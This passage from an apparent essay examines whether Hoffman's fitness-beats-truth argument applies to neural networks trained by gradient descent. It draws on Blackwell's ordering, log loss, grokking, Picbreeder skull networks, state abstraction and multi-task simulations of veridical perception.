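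The examples are better evidence than the limit. Payoffs with a peak in the middle are common, and they preserve order on either side of the peak but not across their whole range. An animal that rarely finds more than enough food is almost always on the rising side.

The step from payoffs to percepts is also questionable. The paper defines a payoff function for one organism, in one state, performing one kind of action. An animal that can act in several ways has several payoff functions, and together these may preserve a structure that no single one preserves.

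### Is tracking payoff a kind of accuracy?

Jonathan Cohen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, denies that the games set truth against untruth. In a 2019 comment in *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, he argues that both sides in the games represent the world accurately, with the losers representing resources and the winners representing payoffs. The designers made payoffs diverge from resources and rewarded only payoffs, so it is no surprise that the animals representing payoffs won.

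In Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, Hoffman replies that payoffs are not features of an objective world, because they cease to exist when the organism does. Cohen answers that having a hand also depends on an organism existing, yet people can perceive their own hands accurately. Hoffman adds that an animal only needs to do better than its competitors, so selection need not make its perceptions accurate even about payoffs.

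They also disagree about whether we must know what a percept means before we can call it false. Hoffman thinks we can check whether percepts preserve the structure of the world without knowing what they mean, just as engineers can measure how much information a telephone line carries without knowing what the callers are talking about.

Cohen replies that the amount of information depends on which differences we count. The signal "one if by land, two if by sea" carries full information about whether the enemy is coming by land or by sea, but none about which sea route the enemy has taken. Similarly, the robot gets 9 points from either 4 or 6 units of water, so a percept that merges the two amounts loses information about water but not about payoff.

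Hoffman then falls back on his argument from counting payoff functions, which needs no assumptions about meaning. Cohen responds that perception does not have to preserve every structure to be accurate. For example, physically different mixtures of light can look the same colour, and most theorists do not conclude from this that colour vision misrepresents the world.

The two agree about which states the winning animals treat as the same. If "veridical" means preserving distinctions that exist independently of the observer, Hoffman is right that an encoding tuned to payoff can fail to be veridical. But an encoding can leave out a distinction without being wrong about anything. For example, a feature in a chess network might predict the result exactly without encoding anything about the king.

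### Too much or too little

Barton Anderson, a vision scientist, argues that payoffs peaking at intermediate quantities count against Hoffman. If an animal's percepts follow the payoff of salt, too little salt and too much produce the same percept. The animal can tell that something is wrong, but not whether to seek salt or avoid it. Anderson concludes that, since payoff does not rise steadily with quantity, animals that correct such imbalances during their lives need percepts that follow the quantity.

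Hoffman and his co-authors reply that an animal can learn from the results of its actions. It can eat some salt and continue only if its condition improves. This would work, but a wrong first guess makes the imbalance worse. An animal that perceives the direction of the imbalance avoids that risk.

Eating salt benefits an animal when its body has too little salt, and drinking water benefits it when its body has too much. An encoding tuned to the payoff of each action therefore has to distinguish shortage from excess. The direction of the imbalance is a fact about the animal's body that also matters for payoff. Anderson is right that merging the two conditions would be harmful, but keeping them separate does not require an encoding that ignores payoff.

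Martínez's second model, in which the animal has to combine two sources of information, is based on bark beetles, some of which choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. The strength of a certain smell varies from 0 to 1, and the payoff peaks at a strength of 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark. Both payoffs are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.15, and both kinds of bark are equally common. The beetle can see the bark, but the part of the beetle that encodes the smell has no access to the bark's colour. Each encoding again has four signals.

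| Encoding of the smell | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Interface tuned to light bark only | 0.395 |
| Interface tuned to both payoffs at once | 0.438 |
| Order-preserving | 0.661 |

With the order-preserving encoding, the beetle prefers the lowest signal on dark bark and the highest on light bark, and it earns about 50% more than with the better of the two interfaces. A smell of 0.2 is excellent on one kind of bark and almost worthless on the other. The second interface gives 0.2 and 0.8 the same signal, so knowing the colour of the bark no longer helps. Martínez calls the two sources synergistic because they give a great deal of information about the payoff together but little separately.

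He also varied the distance between the peaks. The order-preserving encoding won when they were more than about one standard deviation apart, and an interface won when the curves mostly overlapped. Hoffman and two co-authors claim that veridical perception survives only if fitness varies monotonically with truth, always rising or always falling. The order-preserving encoding's win is a counterexample, because neither payoff curve in the beetle model is monotonic.

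Part of the advantage again comes from the readout. Martínez has the beetle read the light-bark interface the same way on both kinds of bark, and it could do better than 0.395 by changing its preferences on dark bark. The model also doesn't show that the beetle needs perfect order. Smells of 0.7 and 0.9 have equal payoffs on light bark and are nearly worthless on dark bark, so an encoding could merge them and keep 0.8 separate while losing almost no payoff. The beetle only has to distinguish smells that call for different choices on at least one kind of bark, which is close to the standard Dalla Riva calls ecological veridicality.

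### Which distinctions are worth having?

The order-preserving encoding and the interfaces in these models have the same number of signals, so the important difference is which values they separate. In a simpler example, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues label four equally likely states 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one of their tasks is to report the first digit.

One encoding groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. It always narrows four possibilities to two, which gives one bit of information, and it allows a correct answer every time. Another encoding groups 00 with 10 and keeps 01 and 11 separate. Half the time it identifies the state exactly, which gives two bits, and half the time it leaves two possibilities, which gives one, so it averages 1.5 bits. But no single answer is right for both 00 and 10, so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

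If the task is to report the second digit, the 1.5-bit encoding allows perfect accuracy and the 1-bit encoding does no better than guessing. We therefore can't tell which encoding is more useful by counting bits.

The statistician David Blackwell found a way to rank some pairs of encodings without knowing the payoffs. Encoding A ranks above encoding B if we can work out B's signals from A's without looking at the world again. The conversion can involve chance, such as tossing a coin to blur two signals together. An animal with A can imitate any animal with B by converting its signals into B's and following the same rule, so its best average score is at least as high whatever the payoffs are. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if A allows at least as high a score as B in every decision problem, we can work out B's signals from A's.

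Neither of the two encodings ranks above the other. Knowing only that the state is 00 or 01 doesn't determine which signal the 1.5-bit encoding would give, and knowing only that it is 00 or 10 doesn't determine the first digit. Which encoding is better can therefore depend on the task.

If we split a group within an encoding, however, the new encoding ranks above the old one. Splitting 00 from 10 in the 1.5-bit encoding raises accuracy on the first digit from 75% to 100%. Splitting 10 from 11 in the 1-bit encoding leaves accuracy at 100%.

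Each split adds half a bit of information. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point and each bit carries a fixed penalty. The first split earns an extra quarter of a point on average, so it raises the net score if the penalty is less than half a point per bit. The second split earns no extra points, so any penalty makes it lower the net score.

Blackwell's ordering also explains the results of the 2010 tournament. Truth's hundred percepts rank above both sets of three, because anyone who knows the exact quantity can work out which colour either rival would see. Truth came first when there was no penalty for using information, and lost only when Mark and colleagues deducted enough from its score for its extra distinctions and its table of payoffs. Neither set of three percepts ranks above the other, and the interface type beat the order-preserving type because its categories suited a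 payoff that peaked at 50.

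## Do the theorem's assumptions hold for a network trained by gradient descent?

The fitness-beats-truth theorem describes animals that already have senses and compete for food, while gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one network to improve a score. Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for gradient descent. One of the most important fails for pretraining but usually holds for reward training.

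### Does the agent earn anything by being right?

In the theorem, an animal's payoff depends on what it eats, not on what it takes the food to be. A footnote in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* distinguishes this kind of fitness function from the loss functions used in statistics. A loss function takes the true state and the observer's estimate as inputs and penalises the gap between them, whereas a fitness function does not take the estimate as an input.

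Label training and next-word training both use loss functions in this sense. The usual one is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If an event happens 70% of the time and the network gives it a probability of q, the average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The table compares this with a reward of one point for guessing correctly whether the event will happen.

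| Forecast q | Average log loss | Average reward for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 0.3 |
| 0.51 | 0.685 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.7 |

Log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true frequency. The reward is the same for every forecast above 0.5, because they all lead to the same guess, so the network only needs an internal signal for whether the outcome is more likely than not.

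This removes the conflict the theorem depends on. Truth loses to Fitness-only when the payoff comes mainly from states other than the most probable one. If the payoff is one point for naming the true state, the expected payoff of naming a state is its probability, so both strategies name the most probable state. Under log loss, the best output is the full set of probabilities, which the most careful animal in the three-food example kept.

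We could still treat a forecast as an action and the negative of its loss as the payoff. Choosing the forecast with the highest expected payoff would then be the best policy, as it always is, but that forecast would also be the accurate one.

Accuracy here means agreement with the training data. If the labels contain systematic mistakes, the network learns to reproduce them. Next-word prediction penalises errors about the text, not about the events the text describes. The loss also applies only to the output, so it doesn't directly measure whether a hidden layer is accurate.

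In reward training, the assumption usually holds. If an automatic checker runs a model's program and tests the results, the reward depends on the program, regardless of what the model's activations encode about it. AlphaZero is a mixed case. The reward comes from winning, but gradient descent trains both of the network's outputs to match targets, so the loss directly penalizes their errors. However, the outputs estimate payoff and good play, so making them more accurate also makes them track payoff better.

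If developers include a score computed from the network's activations in the reward, the payoff depends directly on the internal states, so the assumption fails for reward training too.

### What if the payoff changes?

"Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception" addresses the objection that real payoffs change over time. It argues that both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment, so the proof applies at every moment.

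The reply works for decision rules, provided that Fitness-only uses the new payoffs as soon as they apply. The paper assumes this, since the animal always knows its current payoff function. Suppose that food 1 in the three-food example spoils, and its payoff falls from 20 to 0. The expected payoffs become

F(x₁) = (9/13) × 4 + (3/13) × 3 ≈ 3.46

F(x₂) = (1/5) × 4 + (3/5) × 3 = 2.6

Fitness-only switches from x₂ to x₁. Truth was already choosing x₁ and still does. But an animal that had only evolved a liking for x₂ now earns 2.6, less than Truth earns. To adapt without trial and error, the animal would have needed information to work out the new expected payoffs, such as the probabilities of the three foods.

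The reply fails for encodings, because a new readout can't restore a distinction that the encoding has lost. Hoffman's simulated robot evolved to see 2 to 8 units of water as one colour and 0, 1, 9 and 10 as another. If the payoff changed to one point per unit and all quantities were equally common, squares of either colour would be worth exactly 5 points on average, so the robot couldn't use colour to choose between them. If the robot had divided the scale in the middle, the two colours would average 2.5 and 8 points, although that division was almost useless under the old payoff.

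Payoffs change in reward training as well. Developers of language models often compute the reward with a second network, called a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. If they later retrain the reward model on new comparisons, the same answer can receive a different score. When a network learns chess through self-play, the rules stay the same but the opponent improves. A reckless attack may win against an early version of the network and lose to a later one, so the value of the same position changes. A feature that recorded only whether this kind of position wins would then be out of date, but a feature that recorded which pieces attack the king would still be useful.

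Unlike the robot in this example, a network trained by gradient descent can revise its encoding along with its readout. If the payoff changes slowly, the network can rebuild its features to keep up, so it is under little pressure to learn an encoding that will last. The pressure is stronger when payoffs change faster than the network can relearn, or when each prompt brings a different task. Theorems about many tasks formalize the second case.

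### Learning to perceive and to choose at the same time

The theorem assumes that the payoff function, the prior and the perceptual map are "fixed and known to the organism". A network with random weights has no information about the payoff function or the prior, and its encoding, which corresponds to the perceptual map, changes throughout training.

A small network shows how closely encoding and readout depend on each other. Let the input be x and the output be

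y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, where hᵢ = g(wᵢ · x)

The weights wᵢ determine the encoding, the weights vᵢ form the readout, and g is a fixed function. Let e be the slope of the loss with respect to the output, so that e is zero when no small change in y would help. By the chain rule, the gradients are

for vᵢ: e × hᵢ

for wᵢ: e × vᵢ × g′(wᵢ · x) × x

The readout weight vᵢ is a factor in the gradient for unit i's encoding, so gradient descent doesn't change the encoding of a unit that the readout ignores (vᵢ = 0). The activation hᵢ is likewise a factor in the gradient for the readout weight, so an example on which the unit is silent (hᵢ = 0) doesn't change that weight. The updates to the network's perceptual encoding and to its readout therefore each depend on the current state of the other.

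The theorem applies more directly if we freeze the encoding, as engineers sometimes do when they leave a trained network unchanged and fit a new final layer to its activations. That layer earns the most reward if it chooses the option with the highest expected payoff given those activations. Like the theorem, this result concerns only the readout, not the encoding.

Even then, the network would have to learn the expected payoffs, which the theorem's animals can calculate exactly. With two percepts this is easy, because the average payoff after each one is a good estimate. A chess network rarely meets the same middle-game position twice, so it cannot average the results for each position. It has to estimate a new position's value from properties shared with earlier positions, such as material or attacks on the king.

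This is a reason to expect a network to use some world-tracking features in computing a payoff forecast, but not a proof. The shared properties might be thousands of narrow patterns that happen to predict results and that no chess player would recognise.

### What happens to information that doesn't affect the score?

In the theorem's evolutionary game, animals using a complete Truth strategy compete with animals using a complete Fitness-only strategy, and the type that gains more fitness multiplies. Gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than comparing complete strategies, so the result depends on the network's random initial weights and the path training takes.

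A layer with random initial weights usually gives different inputs different activations, so an untrained network already separates many situations. To become an interface in Hoffman's sense, the network would have to lose the distinctions that don't affect payoff, but losing them would do little to improve the score that gradient descent optimizes.

Suppose the small network above is learning a video game in which the colour of the background has no effect on the score. Unit h₁ tracks the position of an enemy, and unit h₂ tracks the background. At first v₂ is random, so the background adds noise to the output. Gradient descent reduces this noise by moving v₂ towards zero, weakening the response of h₂, or both. Once v₂ reaches zero, the gradient for w₂ is zero too, so h₂ keeps whatever information about the background it still encodes, even though that information no longer affects the output.

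In Dalla Riva's evolutionary model, a distinction with no effect on fitness "can collapse neutrally", because a mutation that merges the two states does not reduce fitness. Gradient descent has no mutations, so a distinction with no effect on reward changes mainly as a side effect of updates to weights that also affect reward in other ways.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* briefly considers random drift and dismisses it as a source of true perception, on the grounds that it is hard to imagine how neutral change could favour veridical percepts. But in a network, a distinction that doesn't affect reward often survives training because it was there from the start. This is a weak kind of veridicality, since a random layer may register that two quantities differ without making it easy for later layers to compute which is larger.

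Many developers add weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero. If a weight receives no gradient from the task, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.03, the weight falls to about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. Weight decay therefore acts as a mild penalty on unused information. It does not reliably remove that information, because even a faint signal can distinguish between inputs, and useless information doesn't fade if it passes through the same weights as useful information.

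Weight decay can have a large effect on what a network learns. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do division modulo 97. They used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and the rest for testing. In a typical run with weight decay, the network mastered the training problems in under 1,000 steps but answered almost none of the test problems correctly until tens of thousands of steps later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The median network reached 99% accuracy on the test problems after 98,000 steps with weight decay and 1.255 million without it.

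For most of that time, the networks' training accuracy was close to perfect, so it did not indicate whether they had memorised the answers or learned a general method. Weight decay made the change from memorising to generalising about 13 times faster. But all eight networks without weight decay eventually generalised too, so gradient descent must itself have some tendency towards the more regular solution.

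Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) measured such a tendency directly in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token at each step, with 432 possible tokens. They then trained a transformer to predict the next token, without any indication that the tokens had parts. The transformer could have tracked the five processes jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or separately, which takes 10.

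The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from about 100 at random initialization to 11 after training. This happened without weight decay, and the results were similar in a model four times as wide.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. When the noise was heavy, they later expanded again and recovered the lost information. This shows that gradient descent can discard information early in training that would improve the score.

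The measure is relative, however. If training greatly strengthens 11 directions, the others can keep their original variation and still make up less than 5% of the total. The two results therefore fit the video-game example, in which useless information becomes less prominent but doesn't necessarily disappear.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks with the same outputs earn the same payoff, but they may work differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found an example in the archive of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 images as parents of the next 15. A small network generated each image by taking the position of each pixel and outputting its colour. Because these networks' inputs are positions on a flat grid, the activity of every neuron can also be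 displayed as a picture.

One line of breeding had produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form, gave a copy new random weights, and used gradient descent to train the copy on the colours of the original image. The copy learned to draw an almost identical skull.

The two networks looked very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network produced irregular patchwork for 12 layers, and symmetry appeared only in its output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth wider or make one eye wink, while doing so in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made no sense.

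They call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network might have tidy features that lie along combinations of neurons. They looked at the main directions of variation in the activations, and they moved all the weights together in random directions, a test that does not depend on how the activations are divided up. The trained network's skull image still lost its shape, while the evolved network's varied in meaningful ways. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLU, a standard activation function, instead of Picbreeder's unusual mixture.

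The two networks give every pixel the same colour, so any payoff based on their outputs would be equal, and neither type would displace the other in the fitness-beats-truth theorem's evolutionary model. Payoff alone therefore does not determine the internal features. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference between the networks as one that appears only under intervention, when someone changes the inside of a network instead of watching what it does. For example, the description "it computes both sides of the face from the same information" would be true of the evolved skull network but not of the trained one.

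The trained network learned from labels, one colour for each pixel, and received no reward, so the experiment is not evidence that gradient descent produces payoff-tracking features. The network's patchwork also doesn't resemble an interface, because a desktop icon is simpler than what it hides, while this network contained far more distinct patterns than the skull required.

The comparison also involves differences other than evolution versus gradient descent. The people who bred the skull's ancestors chose whatever interested them, and symmetry appeared in that lineage long before anything like a skull. The breeding program began with small networks and gradually added neurons. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning and the lack of a fixed target mattered more than the algorithm. They cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same type of evolutionary algorithm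 with Picbreeder images as explicit targets and got networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. If Kumar and colleagues are right, selection for a single fixed payoff could also leave an animal with disorganised internal representations.

### Can gradient descent do better?

Later work suggests the disorder is common but avoidable. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network was partly orderly, with many symmetrical patterns. They also repeatedly removed duplicate neurons from densely connected networks, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining patterns became clearer.

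A network's score is the share of its weights that can be changed, one at a time, while a vision-language model still classifies the picture as showing the same object. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0 on all three test images, while those produced by the new method always scored at least 0.05, and higher with stronger optimisers. The scores also peaked at a number of layers that differed from image to image, so getting orderly features this way takes a good deal of tuning.

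Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, changed the objective instead. While the main network learned to draw a butterfly, a small second network was trained to compress the main network's activations and rebuild them. The main network's loss was its error on the picture plus a penalty for activations that the second network rebuilt badly. Some of the resulting networks had much more symmetrical features but drew the butterfly slightly less accurately. The outcome varied with the random start. Here the training score depended directly on activations, and it changed them in a way that training on the picture alone had not.

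Shai and colleagues present their result as a reason for optimism, because their transformers separated the five hidden processes without any special wiring or penalty. The amount and variety of data may explain the contrast. A transformer that sees many sequences from the same five processes has a better chance of learning what they share than a network that learns a single picture. Kumar and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest training one network on many pictures of skulls.

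Their evidence that the problem affects large models is less direct. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right, which could mean either that its knowledge of addition had become unified or that it had separate methods for more cases. A stronger example is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It encodes the state of the board, but it updates this information using many narrow rules that each apply to a few squares. A network can therefore have features that track the world and still compute them piecemeal.

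### How much room does a network have?

The theorem assumes a finite set of percepts, and its result is trivial unless a percept leaves the animal unsure which state it faces. It doesn't assume a penalty for gathering information, and the preprint explicitly sets aside the extra energy that an animal might need to keep track of the truth. In the simulated games about territories, though, the penalty matters, and the animal that perceived exact quantities won as long as there was none.

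A chess network receives the whole board as input, which establishes where the pieces are but not how the game will continue. Truth and Fitness-only therefore coincide on where the pieces are, as they did when each food had its own percept. A language model receives the whole prompt, but even the whole prompt may not establish who wrote it, what that person wants or which of several claims is true.

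A chess network also has plenty of internal states. Even if each of the 16,384 activations in an AlphaZero layer could only be on or off, there would be about 10⁴⁹³² combinations, compared with roughly 10⁴⁵ legal chess positions. The network performs the same calculations whether or not its activations carry useless distinctions, and chess scoring includes no penalty for them. The penalty that favoured interface percepts in the simulations is therefore mostly absent.

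Language models have less spare capacity because they deal with far more subjects than a layer has neurons. They can encode several features in overlapping sets of neurons (superposition), but the features may then interfere with one another. A useless feature can therefore do slight harm, so gradient descent may suppress it. Even a network with spare capacity may not use it. The wider transformers in Shai and colleagues' experiment still concentrated their activations in a few dimensions.

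The table summarises how each assumption fares, with the last row covering both the theorem's limit on percepts and the simulations' charge for information.

| Assumption | Label training | Pretraining | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff does not depend on the agent's estimate | Fails | Fails | Usually holds |
| Payoff stays fixed, or the readout adapts at once | Usually holds | Holds for the scoring rule, though contexts vary | Often fails with self-play or an updated reward model |
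| Encoding is fixed, and prior and payoffs are known | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Complete strategies compete | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Percepts are few, or information is costly | Mostly fails in wide networks | Holds in part | Mostly fails for chess, holds in part for language models |

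## What must a network represent to do well on one reward, or on many?

What a network must encode depends on how much information the readout needs about each state, and on how many different rewards the network must do well on with the same encoding. It may encode more than it needs, because gradient descent can leave it with distinctions that have no effect on its reward.

### One reward: a robot, six cells and a lamp

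In reinforcement learning, the study of training by reward, merging states is called state abstraction. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares several kinds, which differ in what the merging must preserve. This might be only the best action in each state, the value of every action, or the whole course of future rewards. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, models an environment in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.)

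A small example shows how much the choice matters. A robot stands in a grid with two rows, A and B, and three columns. It can stop, which pays 1 coin and ends the episode, or drive one cell to the right, which pays the number of coins in this table. Driving out of column 3 also ends the episode.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The room also has a lamp, which can be on or off and doesn't affect the robot or the coins. With six cells and two lamp settings, there are 12 states.

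The value of an action is the number of coins the robot collects if it takes that action and then makes the best choices it can. Stopping is worth 1 everywhere. Driving is worth 3 from A1, A2 and B1. It is worth 2 from B2 and nothing from A3 and B3. From A1, for example, the robot earns nothing for its first move, 2 coins for its second, and 1 for stopping in A3.

| What must survive | Groups of cells | Number of groups |
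|---|---|---|
| Best action | A1, A2, B1, B2 (drive); A3, B3 (stop) | 2 |
| Value of every action | A1, A2, B1; B2; A3, B3 | 3 |
| Course of future rewards | A1; A2; B1; B2; A3, B3 | 5 |
| Everything | Each cell, with the lamp on or off | 12 |

Li and colleagues prove that groups that preserve the course of future rewards also preserve the values, and that groups that preserve the values also preserve the best actions. Three groups are enough here for an encoding made only of payoff-tracking features. It would not separate A1 from A2, because they have the same value and the same best action, and differ only in when the coins arrive.

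The shortest list of groups is enough for acting well, but may not be enough for learning to do so. Suppose the robot starts at a fork where one road leads to A1 and pays nothing, and the other leads to B2 and pays half a coin. The road to A1 is better, with a total of 3 coins against 2.5. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the current estimate for the next state. If the robot's encoding merges A1 and B2 because driving is best in both, the algorithm has only one estimate for the two cells, so the half coin makes the worse road look better. Li and colleagues show that Q-learning can go wrong in this way when an encoding preserves only the best actions, but not when it preserves the value of every action.

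### A model that only has to predict values

Some systems also learn a model of their environment, which predicts what each action will lead to, and use it to plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask how accurate such a model has to be. They start with a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a set of functions v that give each state a value. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and every v in these sets, it gives the correct average of

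r + v(s′)

where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state.

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about where the robot goes. Suppose a model predicts that driving from A1 gives no reward and takes the robot to B1, when it really goes to A2. If v is the value of a cell under the best play, B1 and A2 are both worth 3, so the prediction of r + v(s′) is correct. The error would not mislead a robot planning with this model and these values.

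The error matters when the model must also predict the value of a cautious policy that drives in column 1 and stops in column 2. Under that policy, A2 is worth 1 coin and B1 is worth 2, so the model predicts 2 coins for driving from A1, when the robot will get 1. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as we add policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model, is trained for roughly this kind of equivalence.

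These results all give the minimum a network must represent. An encoding may merge A1 with A2, but merging them earns no extra coins. Dalla Riva proves the same for perception on a single task. In his account, if an interface prevails there, it does so because of the available mutations and neutral change among equally fit encodings, not because it performs better.

### Two colours and two thousand payoffs

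Most animals use their perceptions for more than one purpose. In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered whether serving many payoff functions would make perception more truthful. They saw "no principled reason why" it should, but left the question open until someone had built detailed models.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) tests the claim in its title with an evolutionary simulation modelled on those of Hoffman's group. A resource comes in quantities from 1 to 11. Each agent sees every quantity as either red or green, and the colour it sees for a given quantity never changes. In each round, an agent chooses among 2 to 11 different quantities. It knows the payoff function for that round, works out which colour has the higher expected payoff, and takes an item of that colour, so the colour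 it prefers can change from round to round.

The payoff functions are smooth curves whose peaks vary in position and sharpness. Berke and colleagues left out curves that only rise or only fall, because an interface tuned to one of those would preserve order anyway. Each generation had 1,000 agents, which played 100 rounds and then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff. Each of an offspring's 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of switching. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions.

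They counted a colouring as veridical if it preserved order, with all the red quantities on one side of all the green ones. Only 20 of the 2,048 possible colourings use both colours and preserve order.

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which the commonest colouring was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of agents in the final generations divided the scale as evenly as possible, with five quantities in one colour and six in the other. Another 11% differed only in giving a quantity at one end of the scale the wrong colour.

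Two payoff functions were enough to produce a veridical colouring if they differed sharply. In further simulations, Berke and colleagues varied how much the areas under two payoff curves overlapped. When the curves were almost identical, 90% of the simulations produced an interface that did not preserve order. When about half the area overlapped, 91% produced a veridical colouring, and when about a tenth overlapped, all of them did. Martínez's bark beetles, whose two payoff curves peak at different strengths of smell, fit the same pattern.

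Suppose one payoff peaks at 2 units and the other at 10. Dividing the scale in the middle gives one colour to quantities that suit the first task and the other colour to those that suit the second. This colouring preserves order and is also the interface that best serves the two payoffs. Berke and colleagues accept this, and say that the distinction between interface and veridical perception dissolves when goals multiply.

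"Veridical" is a weak standard here, since an agent with two colours cannot tell 1 unit from 5. The result also depends on smooth payoffs, meaning that neighbouring quantities are worth similar amounts. If payoffs varied erratically from one quantity to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no preference for colourings that preserve order. They defend the smoothness assumption by asking why an animal would perceive a dimension unrelated to its payoffs. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* makes the opposite assumption, giving every payoff function equal weight, however jagged.

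### When do tasks force two states apart?

Dalla Riva provides the mathematics that Hoffman and Singh asked for. In his model, the world has a finite number of states, and an encoding sorts them into at most M percepts. A task f gives each state a number, such as its payoff, and the agent has to estimate that number from its percept. Its best estimate is the average of f over the states that produce the percept, weighted by their probabilities. The encoding's *risk* is the squared error of these estimates, averaged over all states and tasks.

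The central quantity is the task distance between two states:

σ²(w, w′) = the average over tasks of (f(w) − f(w′))²

More frequent tasks count for more in this average. The tasks *separate* two states if the distance between them is greater than zero, which means that the agent will sometimes face a task on which the two states have different numbers. States at zero distance from each other form a group. Dalla Riva proves that the risk is zero if and only if the encoding never merges states from different groups, so zero risk requires at least as many percepts as groups. An encoding that merges two separated states has a risk of at least the product of their probabilities and the distance between them.

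The earlier example of four equally likely states (00, 01, 10 and 11) shows how the number of groups grows when tasks are added. If the only task is to report the first digit, the distance between 00 and 01 is 0 and the distance between 00 and 10 is 1. The states form two groups, so two percepts are enough. If half the tasks are to report the second digit instead, states that differ in one digit are at a distance of 1/2 and states that differ in both are at a distance of 1. No two states are at a distance of zero, so the agent needs four percepts.

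If the agent has fewer than four, it has to merge separated states, and it does best by merging those that are closest together.

| Percepts available | Best encoding when both digits matter equally | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four states merged | 1/4 |
| 2 | States grouped by one of the digits | 1/8 |
| 3 | One pair merged that shares a digit | 1/16 |
| 4 | Every state separate | 0 |

If nine tasks in ten require the first digit, grouping by the first digit has a risk of 0.025 and grouping by the second has a risk of 0.225. When percepts are scarce, it is better to use them for the distinctions that matter most often. Dalla Riva's example is a bird of prey, which may see movement in fine detail but the texture of still objects poorly.

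Task distance also explains the even split in the simulations by Berke and colleagues. When payoffs are smooth and their peaks are spread along the whole scale, neighbouring quantities are close in task distance and those at opposite ends are far apart. The best two groups are therefore the lower and upper halves of the scale.

Adding a task never reduces the number of groups, because two states that one task separates stay separate whatever the other tasks are. An encoding that suits a growing range of tasks therefore has to become finer, if enough percepts are available. But it need not become complete. If no task depends on the lamp in the robot's room, the robot does not have to encode it, however many tasks are added.

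### Small distances and exact ties

The theorem requires the agent to estimate payoffs, which is more demanding than choosing well. Driving is best in both A1 and B2, but B2 is worth less, so the robot needs only two groups of cells to act well and three to estimate its payoffs. Dalla Riva notes that the condition for zero risk holds for any penalty under which honest estimates are strictly best. Log loss is such a penalty, but a reward for taking the right action is not. So when an agent is trained on reward, the theorem may require it to represent distinctions that never change what it does.

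A nonzero distance may also be too small to matter. In one set of Dalla Riva's simulations, the world had 11 states and the agents had 11 percepts, enough to keep every state separate. When the tasks placed all pairs of states about equally far apart, an average of 63% of the population evolved encodings that kept them all separate. When the tasks left some pairs very close, with a smallest distance of about 0.009, only about 1% did. Yet the average risk was slightly lower in the second population. Its members merged states that their tasks barely distinguished. This had almost no effect on their performance, so selection was too weak to remove these encodings as fast as mutation produced them.

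Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents its world in detail, even where the theorem implies that perfect performance requires it. A network that scores 99% on its tasks could likewise still merge many states.

Dalla Riva observes that if a single payoff function gives every state a real number drawn from a continuous distribution, two states have exactly the same payoff with probability zero. One task is therefore enough to separate all the states. This affects a popular argument for interfaces, because an encoding that merges only states of equal payoff merges nothing.

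The counting argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* uses a limited list of payoff values, and such lists often give different states the same payoff. If ten states draw their payoffs at random from ten values, the chance that all ten payoffs differ is about 0.04%. With 1,000 values, it is about 96%.

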